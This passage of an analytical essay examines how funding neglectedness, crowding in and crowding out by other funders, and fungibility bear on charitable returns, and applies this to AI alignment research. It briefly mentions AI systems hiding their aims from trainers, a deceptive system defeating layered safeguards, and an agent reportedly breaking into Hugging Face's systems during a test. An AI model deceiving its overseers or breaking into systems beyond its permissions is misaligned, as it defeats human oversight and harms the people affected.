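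A better study would therefore group research areas by their total past funding and estimate the effect of a windfall in each group. It would follow the results for decades, including results in other fields, and measure health as well as patents. If areas with ten times the past funding gained about a tenth as much from each extra dollar, a donor could infer marginal returns from budgets, as the heuristic recommends. The donor could do this even if part of the difference came from the areas' merit, because the donor only needs to know what returns a small budget predicts.

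Such a study couldn't cover fields too small to have borderline applications. For those, a funder could list neglected fields that seem equally promising, randomly choose which ones receive a first large grant, and publish the results for all of them.

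## How other funders respond to new money

A first large grant to a neglected field may persuade other funders to join, or it may convince them that the field no longer needs their money. The derivation of the one-over-resources rule leaves out both reactions. It relies on what Cotton-Barratt calls "unresponsive funding", the assumption that until someone solves the problem, other people spend what they would have spent anyway.

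He thought this was probably right in the very short term. In the medium term, extra resources might or might not attract more, and in the long term they might displace other money, as funders notice that the best opportunities are gone. He kept the assumption because he expected it to be roughly correct, and asked for data on how it fails.

The timing of a funder's reaction matters as well as its size. Suppose a donor gives a dollar today, and another funder responds by giving a dollar less in ten years. The field's cumulative funding ends up where it would have been anyway, but it is a dollar higher for those ten years, so the solution may come sooner.

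### Adding a response to the formula

Suppose each new dollar changes what other people spend on the problem by c dollars. If c is −0.8, they withdraw 80 cents, which is crowding out. If c is +1, they add a dollar of their own, which is crowding in. The problem gains 1 + c dollars in total, so:

- Change in the chance of success = (1 + c)/(zw)

The money that others withdraw will do some good elsewhere, and the money they add would have done some good elsewhere. Let M be the marginal return when other funders don't react, which is V/(zw) for a problem worth V, and let N be the good a dollar does in its next use. Then:

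- Expected good done by the new dollar = (1 + c)·M − c·N = M + c·(M − N)

Suppose two problems are each worth $13.8 billion if solved, and the box width is 13.8, as in the running example. People have spent $100 million on one and $1 billion on the other, so M is $10 for the neglected problem and $1 for the crowded one. The last two columns set N to $0.80, following Cotton-Barratt's example in which displaced money does 80% as much good as the donor's own.

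| c | Change in the chance of success, relative to no reaction | Neglected problem, ignoring N | Crowded problem, ignoring N | Neglected problem, counting N | Crowded problem, counting N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.2 times | $2 | $0.20 | $2.64 | $0.84 |
| 0 | the same | $10 | $1 | $10 | $1 |
| +1 | 2 times | $20 | $2 | $19.20 | $1.20 |

If we ignore N, other funders' reactions can cancel a tenfold difference in neglectedness. A dollar does $2 of good in either field if c is −0.8 for the neglected problem and +1 for the crowded one. Their reactions can also double the difference to twentyfold if c is +1 for the neglected problem and 0 for the crowded one.

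Counting N makes other funders' reactions less important, because c multiplies M − N. A reaction matters only to the extent that money does more good in this field than in its next use. In the case where its advantage vanished, the neglected problem is now 2.2 times better. For the crowded problem, M and N are close, so even a large error in c hardly changes the answer. If informed funders always moved their money to equalise returns, c would be close to −1 in the fields they fund, and a donor's dollar would do about N good.

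N can matter more than M for people who raise money for a cause. Many organisations try to influence what other people give to, as abrahamrowe (2025) points out in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less*. An organisation that attracts a million dollars to an excellent programme has achieved little if the donors would otherwise have given the money to one nearly as good.

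### Fungibility

A grant can allow another funder to stop paying for something, and donors find this harder to see than what their own grant paid for. GiveWell explains this with a wedding registry. If a great-aunt has already bought the toaster, the next guest buys something else, so the great-aunt's money has in effect paid for that other gift. Money is fungible when people can redirect it in this way, and earmarking a grant doesn't prevent it.

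GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes how its method of accounting for other funders' responses changed. In its made-up example, a charity spends $5,000 on pills, which causes the government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and the programme saves 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its $5,000. GiveWell used to count everyone's costs equally, which gives $10 per life. From 2014 to 2016 it would have discounted the government's costs by half, giving $7.50. Since late 2017 it has counted only the charity's $5,000 and subtracted the 250 lives, giving $6.67. The formula above gives the same result as the last method. The programme saves 0.1 lives per dollar, the government's next-best use saves 0.05 and c is +1, so the charity's dollar saves 0.15.

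For real charities, GiveWell has to guess what would have happened without their funding. In 2017 it estimated a chance of about 40% that a marginal bednet distribution would go unfunded without the Against Malaria Foundation. It had some evidence for this, as other funders had paid for some of the distributions that the foundation considered but didn't fund. The adjustment made the foundation look 20% less cost-effective. With a 60% chance of displacing other funders' money, the reduction would have been much larger if that money would have done no good elsewhere.

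The same method doubled the estimate for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a deworming charity, compared with counting all costs equally. Governments and drug companies paid about 60% of the costs of its programmes, and GiveWell thought they would mostly have used those resources less well. GiveWell warns that these adjustments involve more guesswork than most of its analysis. They also cover only the short term, so they exclude the possibility that a government will eventually take over a programme that a charity has shown to work.

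A charity can also respond to a gift restricted to deworming by shifting its unrestricted funds to other work, such as water and sanitation. Joshi, of the charity evaluator SoGive, chose 10% as a middle estimate of this effect for the same deworming charity, from a very wide range. Assuming the other work was worth nothing, this lowered the charity's estimated cost-effectiveness by 13%.

Governments that receive aid have the most room to shift their own spending. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, discuss an estimate by Lu and colleagues that each extra dollar of health aid between 1995 and 2006 reduced governments' own health spending by at least 43 cents. The estimate was contested. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), two of whom had worked on it, defended it in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods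 Needed*, but agreed that measuring displacement properly would take more data and better methods. More recently, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* also found that aid paid through government budgets displaces government health spending.

Some donors try to prevent aid from displacing government spending by requiring the government to contribute. One donor interviewed for *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal* asks the government to add at least 25% of what the donor provides. But a government can meet such a condition with money from another health programme, so that c is +0.25 for the project and zero for health as a whole. Senegalese officials disagreed about whether aid had displaced their government's spending.

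If new money displaces old money, we might expect other funders to step in when money leaves. Recent cuts to American funding for HIV programmes are one test of this. According to CIDRAP's *Reports detail scope, impact of global HIV funding cuts*, total funding from all other donor governments was flat in 2025. This suggests a c of about zero over one year, as Cotton-Barratt expected, but the other governments may also have had less to give. Their contributions had already halved since 2011.

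### Government grants and private donations

Economists have studied how donors respond when a charity receives a government grant. In the simplest theory, donors care only about how much the charity can spend, so they cut their gifts by the full amount of the grant and c is −1. Real donors also give because they enjoy it or want to look generous, so they cut their gifts by less.

NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* summarises work by the economists James Andreoni and Abigail Payne. Among more than 8,000 American charities, private donations fell by about three quarters of the value of government grants. Among more than 13,000 Canadian charities, they fell by close to 100% of that value.

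Most of this happened because the charities did less fundraising after they received a grant. In the American data, this reduction accounted for 70% of the fall. If the charities had kept fundraising as before, c would have been about −0.2 instead of −0.75. Canadians who gave directly, rather than by attending events such as gala dinners, even gave more after a grant. So a donor may be able to change c by choosing the terms of the gift. *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* suggests requiring charities to match part of a government grant with new donations.

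Results from Britain point the other way. Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith studied more than 5,000 applications for large National Lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. A panel scored the applications and then met to choose the winners, sometimes picking a charity over one with a slightly higher score. The economists compared changes in winners' and losers' incomes. Winning a grant raised a charity's total income, and the effect outlasted the year of the award. The data also suggested crowding in, meaning that income from other sources rose too.

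Estimates of how donors respond to government funding depend heavily on a study's method. *Government support and charitable donations* (2016), a meta-analysis, found that an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by an average of 64 cents in experiments, but was associated with a 6-cent increase in non-experimental data. Bias in the non-experimental data could explain part of the gap. After an earthquake, both the government and private donors give more to the Red Cross, which looks like crowding in even if neither influenced the other. Experiments may also exaggerate crowding out, since a participant who has just been told about a grant is more likely to react to it than a donor who never hears of it.

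### Public money and private research

For research, the evidence leans towards crowding in. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviews about twenty years of studies and concludes that public support generally leads companies to spend more of their own money on research. In an earlier survey it cites, about 60% of studies found crowding in, and the rest found crowding out or no clear effect. *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* gives a similar share for those last two outcomes combined, at 40–45% of estimates.

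As with the NIH windfalls, the better studies use public money that arrived for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) use changes in defence research funding, which depend largely on military priorities. Using data on industries across the OECD and on French firms, they find that government-funded research raises private research spending. Because they study whole industries as well as single firms, their result is more relevant than most to a donor who wants to know how other funders in a field will respond to new money.

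The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (2016), a meta-analysis that corrects for journals' tendency to publish striking results, rejects crowding out but finds no evidence of substantial extra private spending, which implies a c near zero. *Crowding in or Crowding Out?*, which compares Czech firms just above and below the cutoff for a subsidy, finds a much larger effect in small and medium-sized firms. Each unit of subsidy to these firms was associated with about 2.5 units of additional research spending, so c is at least 1.5 even if the 2.5 includes the subsidy itself.

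Percentages can make crowding in look larger than it is. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, followed 3,460 science departments at American universities from 2010 to 2014. A 1% rise in federal funding was associated with increases of 0.47% in industry funding, 0.41% in nonprofit funding and 0.22% in state and local government funding. But the federal government pays for 63% of research at these universities, and the other three pay for only 5–6% each. An extra federal dollar was associated with roughly 4 cents from industry, 4 from nonprofits and 2 from state and local governments, for a c of about +0.1. Two earlier estimates they cite were higher, at 26 and 62 cents. They do not claim that the federal money caused the other funding.

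Extra spending may not mean extra research, either. Fornaro describes a study of OECD countries in which subsidies raised research spending more than research employment, possibly because part of the money went into higher wages. In China, firms responded to a tax incentive partly by relabelling other expenses as research. A donor who measured c in dollars would count both higher wages and relabelled expenses as new resources for the field.

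Over longer periods, there is little sign of the displacement that Cotton-Barratt thought possible. In one American study in the review, private research spending stayed higher for up to eight years after a rise in public research. In another, places and technologies that received government research money during the Second World War were still producing more patents decades later, mainly because firms and workers had gathered there. These results concern very large programmes, and a private grant of a few million dollars might not have a similar effect.

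### Empty fields and full ones

If nobody else funds a problem or was about to, new money can't crowd anyone out, so c can't be negative. GiveWell's estimates for malaria follow this pattern. Seasonal preventive medicine had fewer alternative funders than bednets, and GiveWell thought a marginal programme had a 70% chance of going unfunded without its charity, compared with 40% for bednets.

A first grant can also make later gifts worthwhile. If a new building costs more than any one donor can pay, each may hold back because the others do. Fundraisers therefore often collect about 30% of the total from a few large donors before they announce the campaign. In an untouched field with high set-up costs, the first grant may likewise make others willing to give. Other donors may also take the grant as a sign that someone has examined the work and thought well of it.

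Several results fit this account. In the British lottery study, crowding in was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million. Heutel (2014), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, found that government grants attracted more donations to younger charities, about which donors presumably knew less. Fornaro reports that when Brazil set up public agricultural research centres from the 1970s onward, they produced additional research on Brazilian soils and crops without displacing other institutions' research.

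But a small charity can work in a field that isn't neglected. If a grant to one small animal charity attracts donations that would have gone to another, c is positive for the charity and zero for the field. Small companies may respond most strongly to subsidies simply because they find it harder to borrow. A European study in Fornaro's review tried to separate the effect of the money from that of the approval that came with it, and found that approval alone was not associated with better performance.

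Lanahan and colleagues found, by contrast, that industry and nonprofit funding responded more strongly to federal money in the departments that already spent the most on research. In the largest mathematics and computer science departments, a 1% rise in federal funding went with a rise of more than 1% in both industry and nonprofit funding. Other funders may prefer to pay for research where there are already laboratories and staff, which an empty field lacks.

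Results can attract funders, just as money can. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Impacts of First-in-Class Drug Approvals on Future in-Class Innovation* argues that the first approved drug for a disease shows other companies that approval is possible and encourages more patients to seek a diagnosis. In more than half of the drug classes in one analysis, a later drug gained the largest market share. Lipitor was the fifth statin to reach the market, more than nine years after the first.

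This shows that a first success need not deter followers, but it may not have attracted them either, since some of the later drugs may already have been in development. A very good first drug can also slow the development of later ones. Fewer patients joined trials of new treatments after breakthroughs for HIV and hepatitis C. The paper acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on the overall effect. It was prompted by the case of Alzheimer's drugs, and the centre's funders include companies developing them.

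If new money usually crowds in other funding in empty fields and crowds it out in full ones, the heuristic understates the case for neglected problems. If c is +1 for the neglected problem in the table and −0.8 for the crowded one, the neglected problem's advantage grows from 10 times to 23 times, counting N. The evidence is too thin to make this a general rule. It also mostly concerns government money, whereas the donor usually needs to know how others react to a private grant. Heutel looked for an effect of private donations on government grants and found none.

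A donor can therefore reasonably assume that c is zero unless they know something about the other funders. The value should be well below zero if a large foundation has the same project on its list, and above zero if others have said they would join once somebody paid the set-up costs.

To learn whether c depends on neglectedness, a funder could extend the experiment of giving first grants to randomly chosen neglected fields. For ten years, it would record everyone else's spending in the chosen fields and in those not chosen, and ask new funders what they would have funded instead. Any funder can already run a cheaper check by following up the projects it nearly funded and counting how many went ahead with someone else's money, as GiveWell did with bednets. If most did, much of the funder's own money is probably displacing other people's.

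## The argument applied to alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it concerns future systems, which may be capable enough to hide their aims from the people who train them. The field is young and small, and people disagree about whether the problem will turn out to be easy, very hard or impossible. The argument from unknown difficulty therefore seems to suit it well:

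1. A solution would be worth a great deal, because it would remove some chance of a catastrophe.
2. The effort a solution needs could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude.
3. The field will have put in little effort, in total, by the time people need a solution.
4. So the next dollar, or the next researcher, has an unusually high expected return.

80,000 Hours makes a shorter version of this argument in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. It estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from AI that can compete with humans at almost all cognitive work. The Nature Conservancy alone has 3,000–4,000 employees, and the World Health Organisation has more than 8,000. 80,000 Hours concludes that AI risks are "severely neglected", so each extra person can make a bigger difference. But it says factory farming is even more neglected, and that the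 potential scale of the harm is a big part of why it ranks AI higher. Someone who accepts that estimate of the stakes could therefore still rank AI near the top after the field had grown a good deal.

The evidence for the second premise is mostly that people disagree about how hard alignment is. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes some people who think it virtually impossible to reduce the risks without stopping all AI development, and others who expect existing techniques to make misalignment easy to avoid. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, most respondents thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. Someone who takes all these views seriously cannot narrow their estimate of the difficulty to a single order of magnitude.

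### Counting the field

80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI in 2022. For 2025 it cites a count of 1,100 full-time workers, about 600 of them on technical research and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. That count is based on estimates of the relevant staff at each organisation on a list. It includes 90 technical staff at four large AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta), as well as 75 people in all at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US government's centre for AI standards.

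Readers of the count found errors in both directions. One, who worked at a university centre listed with 10 people, said the centre had about 18. He also thought the method missed many academics who work on safety without calling it that, as well as several Chinese groups. Another worked at a centre listed with 25 people and estimated that only about a quarter of its work concerned advanced AI. 80,000 Hours suspects 1,100 is too low, so it prefers "a few thousand", but adds that not all of these people work on AI systems that seek power.

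Funding is harder to count because nobody outside the AI companies knows how they divide their research budgets. Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026), one of the funder's grantmakers, expects it to direct about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main donor alone. All AI safety grantmakers together directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025.

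One company's programme can double a total like that. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help operators of essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The money pays for AI tools, training and technical aid. It may well make the world safer from AI, but it doesn't fund research on how to give an AI system the right aims, so a donor estimating how crowded alignment is should leave nearly all of it out.

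Product safety work is harder to classify. Most leading AI models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. 80,000 Hours lists this method among the technical approaches to alignment, but it also makes models pleasant to use, so companies would pay for it anyway. Whether it counts as progress on alignment depends on whether it will still work on systems whose output people can no longer judge, and 80,000 Hours warns that it might not. If it does, the field has done far more of the necessary work than one would guess from its headcount.

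AI systems also do some of the research. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that companies like OpenAI had enough hardware to run about seven million "digital workers" on the tasks AI was then good at, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. If companies assigned 1% of the seven million to alignment, these 70,000 workers would outnumber human alignment researchers many times over. They could do only some of a researcher's tasks. But if they became able to do all of them, the total effort could rise tenfold in a year or two, and earlier human work would be valuable mainly for giving them a good direction to continue in.

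### What $100 million buys

The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate of the real odds. Suppose people have spent $2 billion on alignment so far, which is at least the right order of magnitude. The technical staff in the 2025 count had grown by about 21% a year, which implies roughly 3,500 researcher-years in total. At an assumed $300,000 per researcher-year for pay, computing and overheads, that work cost about $1 billion. Doubling this allows for governance work and the people the count missed.

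Suppose also that the problem's difficulty could lie anywhere between $100 million and $1 trillion, with equal probability for each doubling. This box spans four orders of magnitude, so its width is ln(10,000), or 9.2. Judged at the outset, another $100 million adds:

- ln(2.1/2)/9.2, or about 0.5 percentage points, to the chance of success if the total would otherwise stay at $2 billion
- ln(10.1/10)/9.2, or about 0.1 percentage points, if the field will reach $10 billion before the deadline anyway

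The second figure is the relevant one for a donor who expects the field to keep growing, and the prospect of $10 billion isn't remote, since one funder already gives about $1 billion a year to AI work. Counting the first $2 billion as a failure would raise both figures by about half. But people can't yet test today's methods on the systems they are meant for, so they might not have recognised a solution if someone had found one.

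The value of such small chances depends on the stakes. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave an average 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 0.38%. Suppose that one of those figures is the risk if nobody solves alignment, and that a solution would remove the risk entirely. The table counts only the 8 billion people alive today.

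| Total spending by the deadline without the extra $100 million | Chance of success added | Cost per expected life saved, if the risk is 3% | Cost per expected life saved, if the risk is 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.53 points | $80 | $620 |
| $10 billion | 0.11 points | $390 | $3,000 |
| $100 billion | 0.011 points | $3,800 | $30,000 |

The cheapest life-saving programmes cost around $3,000 per life. On the superforecasters' figure, alignment research stops looking better than those programmes once its total cost reaches about $10 billion. On the experts' figure, the limit is nearly $80 billion. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent makes the limit far higher. 80,000 Hours expects both groups would give higher figures now than in 2022. But some of the extinction risk comes from people who might misuse AI, and solving alignment wouldn't remove that risk.

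Even in the most favourable row, $100 million has a 99.5% chance of making no difference to whether people solve the problem. The 2024 essay against point estimates of difficulty recommends "moderate fatalism", particularly about alignment, which means doing worthwhile work without expecting to make the difference. The essay is more hopeful about cases where someone can picture a possible approach to the problem and explain why others would ignore it.

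### The ratio of alignment to capabilities spending

Supporters of more funding often cite a different number, the small ratio of spending on safety to spending on making AI more capable. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) repeats a remark by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg that investment in safety roles looks "like a rounding error" next to the money for more powerful systems. The formula contains only the value of a solution, the effort towards it and the width of the box, so this ratio isn't what it counts as neglectedness. If spending on capabilities doubles and nothing else changes, the ratio halves, but $100 million still adds 0.53 points.

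The ratio between alignment and capabilities spending matters if more capable systems take more effort to align. In the extreme case, the effort required rises in proportion to capabilities spending. A tenfold rise in that spending then raises the whole range of possible requirements by a factor of ten, and the chance of success at any given total of alignment work falls by 25 percentage points. To restore the original chance, the field would have to multiply its own total by ten. On this assumption, the ratio is a good measure of how well prepared the field is.

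The ratio of alignment to capabilities spending is still a poor guide to what the next dollar does. Adding 5% to the field's total raises the chance of success by about half a percentage point anywhere within the range of funding the problem might require, so a small ratio is no reason to expect more from $100 million. If the ratio were very small, the money could even be useless. After a hundredfold rise in capabilities spending, the range would start at $10 billion, and adding $100 million to the field's $2 billion would achieve nothing unless much more followed. Keeping the requirement 5% lower would also be worth about as much as adding 5% to the research, so people who accept that the requirement rises with capabilities spending have a reason to care about the pace of AI development as well as the alignment budget.

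Nobody has shown that the requirement rises in this way. More capable systems may be better at hiding their aims, but they may also be better at alignment research, which would reduce the human effort required. Anyone who argues from the ratio needs to say which effect they expect to be larger.

### Whether companies and new donors will fill the gap

People who think the field is still far too small can cite the illustration in the box, where a tenfold increase in effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Few other uses of money offer anything similar for a problem this important. In Grace's survey, 70% of the AI researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The field grew three- or fourfold between 2022 and 2025, which would cut the value of one more researcher by a similar factor if people had expected the field to stay small. But anyone who expected this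 growth had already included it in their forecast of total effort, so they have no reason to lower their estimate now.

A common objection is that companies will solve the problem for commercial reasons, because nobody would buy a house-cleaning robot that also tried to disempower its owner. 80,000 Hours replies that customers and developers can only react to failures they can see. A system that successfully hid its aims would sell as well as a safe one, and companies rushing to release new models might not find out in time.

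Both sides may be right about different parts of the work. OpenAI made its $1 billion commitment less than two months after one of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. Companies spend heavily after a public and embarrassing failure. A donor who funds work on visible failures is therefore likely to displace company money, while work on failures that don't show in a product gets much less commercial support. If so, the heuristic is a good reason to fund work on the less visible failures, but only a weak reason to fund alignment as a whole.

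The wealth that AI companies have created is another reason to expect the gap to close. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at almost $80 billion, and at the price of the company's share offering in November it was worth $112 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) adds up the other sources: a Public Benefit Fund that holds 5% of the company, shares that employees have pledged, and the shares with which Anthropic will match them. Together those were worth roughly another $136 billion at the offering price.

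If 5% of this money went to alignment before the deadline, the illustrative total would rise by about $12 billion, from $2 billion to more than $14 billion. The next $100 million would then add about 0.07 points instead of 0.53. So the field may soon be much less neglected, even if only a small share of the new wealth goes to alignment.

It could also take years. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't decided when they will give, how much or to whom. They may have to hold their shares for up to a year after the offering, and many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. Anthropic has announced no timetable for its fund. Its recent commitments include $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, starting with a food bank and a shelter, and $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs. Excluding the founders'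 shares, the promised shares fell in value by $12 billion between the Thursday of the company's stock-market debut and the following Monday.

Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found charities for causes from global health to animal welfare preparing to compete for the money. He cites an estimate that leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. The OpenAI Foundation has made "AI resilience" one of its three initial programmes, alongside life sciences. None of this determines what share alignment research will receive. Some critics also expect Anthropic's owners to favour funding research that suits the company over activism against it. If they are right, parts of the field would remain as neglected as before.

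How the new wealth affects a donor today depends mostly on the deadline for a solution. If the deadline is the end of 2027, little of that wealth will arrive in time, and the case for giving now is close to the one in the first row of the table. If it is 2035, most of the pledges could have become grants by then. The lower rows apply to a donor whose money only adds to the total, unless that money can pay for something that large funders will still ignore.

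### Scarce people and scarce ideas

Money adds to the field's effort only if someone can spend it. lukeprog writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but only a tiny number of advisers can find and check projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If nobody fills the post, that money will usually go unspent for another year.

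The post is a job advertisement, and stressing the shortage helps attract applicants. Delaying a grant by a year also does little harm unless the deadline is near or early grants help the field grow. lukeprog says that many employees of leading AI companies expect AI research to be fully automated within a year or two. If they are right, the delay could eliminate nearly all of the grant's benefit.

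In the comments, the writer Scott Alexander doubted that money was so hard to spend. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well. He also described the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people to investigate for a month or two and then gives away millions. lukeprog answered that such organisations might want a wider range of funders, be waiting for a review, or have good uses for the money that still fall below Coefficient Giving's standard.

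Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that the field had about 50 grantmakers for 1,400 workers, or one for every 28, which he thought was plenty. He suggested that some grantmakers should do the work themselves. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the better comparison was with everyone who could work in the field if they had funding. That comparison makes sense for a funder who creates new organisations and recruits people to run them, which takes far more time than judging applications. But it also makes the shortage of grantmakers impossible to measure, since almost anyone might be a future recruit.

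Would-be researchers don't seem scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000–2,500 people will finish research fellowships in the field in 2026, about twice the 2025 count of everyone working in it. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The shortage is in particular jobs. Coefficient Giving can hire only so many early-career staff without more managers, and it has trouble finding founders for new projects. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that training and organising others is "badly neglected" because many qualified people prefer to do the research themselves.

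These claims change who should follow the heuristic. A person who could found or manage an organisation may add a lot to a well-funded field. A small donor adds little to the billions already available, but could fund groups that want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, or projects that Coefficient Giving has no time to examine. lukeprog confirms that money from other sources is scarcer than money from Coefficient Giving.

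A shortage of ideas would be harder to fix. Coefficient Giving lists dozens of projects it wants people to start, such as a scorecard for AI companies and better ways to monitor models' written reasoning. These might help a lot, but most are ways to measure or monitor AI systems. Keeping control of systems that people can't evaluate may require a new method, and candidates such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge are still at the research stage. If the field lacks a good approach, Wu's model of switching between approaches describes it better than a running total does, and spending another $100 million on an approach that can't work would not raise the chance of success.

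### Whether alignment is one problem

The box assumes a threshold at which the problem is solved, and many people in the field don't expect one. 80,000 Hours describes a strategy of "defense in depth", which combines many safeguards that each have weaknesses. Suppose that every safeguard costs the same and stops half of the failures that get past the others. The first removes 50% of the risk and the second 25%, but the tenth removes only 0.1%. Under logarithmic returns, the tenth would be worth about a tenth as much as the first. The first few safeguards would therefore be very valuable, but later ones would soon become a poor investment. This arithmetic fails if one deceptive system can defeat several safeguards at once, which is the possibility that worries alignment researchers most.

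Others doubt that alignment is a special problem. 80,000 Hours cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that future AI systems will be tools under human control and won't pursue goals of their own. If they are right, keeping AI safe is a long series of ordinary engineering jobs, and a donor can't learn much about one job from past spending on another. The critic who described the vaccination recipe doubts that any amount of technical research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero. If so, a donor who multiplies the whole risk by the chance of solving alignment will overstate the benefit.

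The model can account for some of these doubts. Suppose a donor gives a 30% chance that ordinary product development will be enough, a 30% chance that no amount of research would work in time, and a 40% chance that the difficulty lies in the box. Each estimate of the added chance of success then falls to 40% of its earlier value, so $100 million adds 0.2 percentage points when the total is $2 billion and 0.04 points when it is $10 billion. This correction is smaller than the one for future spending, so much of the argument still holds even with quite serious doubts about whether the problem has a solution, provided the donor still thinks the box fairly describes the remaining possibilities.

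A donor who rejects the box has to judge the work project by project, and the record so far is mixed. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that trained five fellows. It became MATS, which now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. But one commenter on lukeprog's post thought the same funder's grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Both examples were chosen after the fact, so neither shows how the funder's early grants did as a whole.
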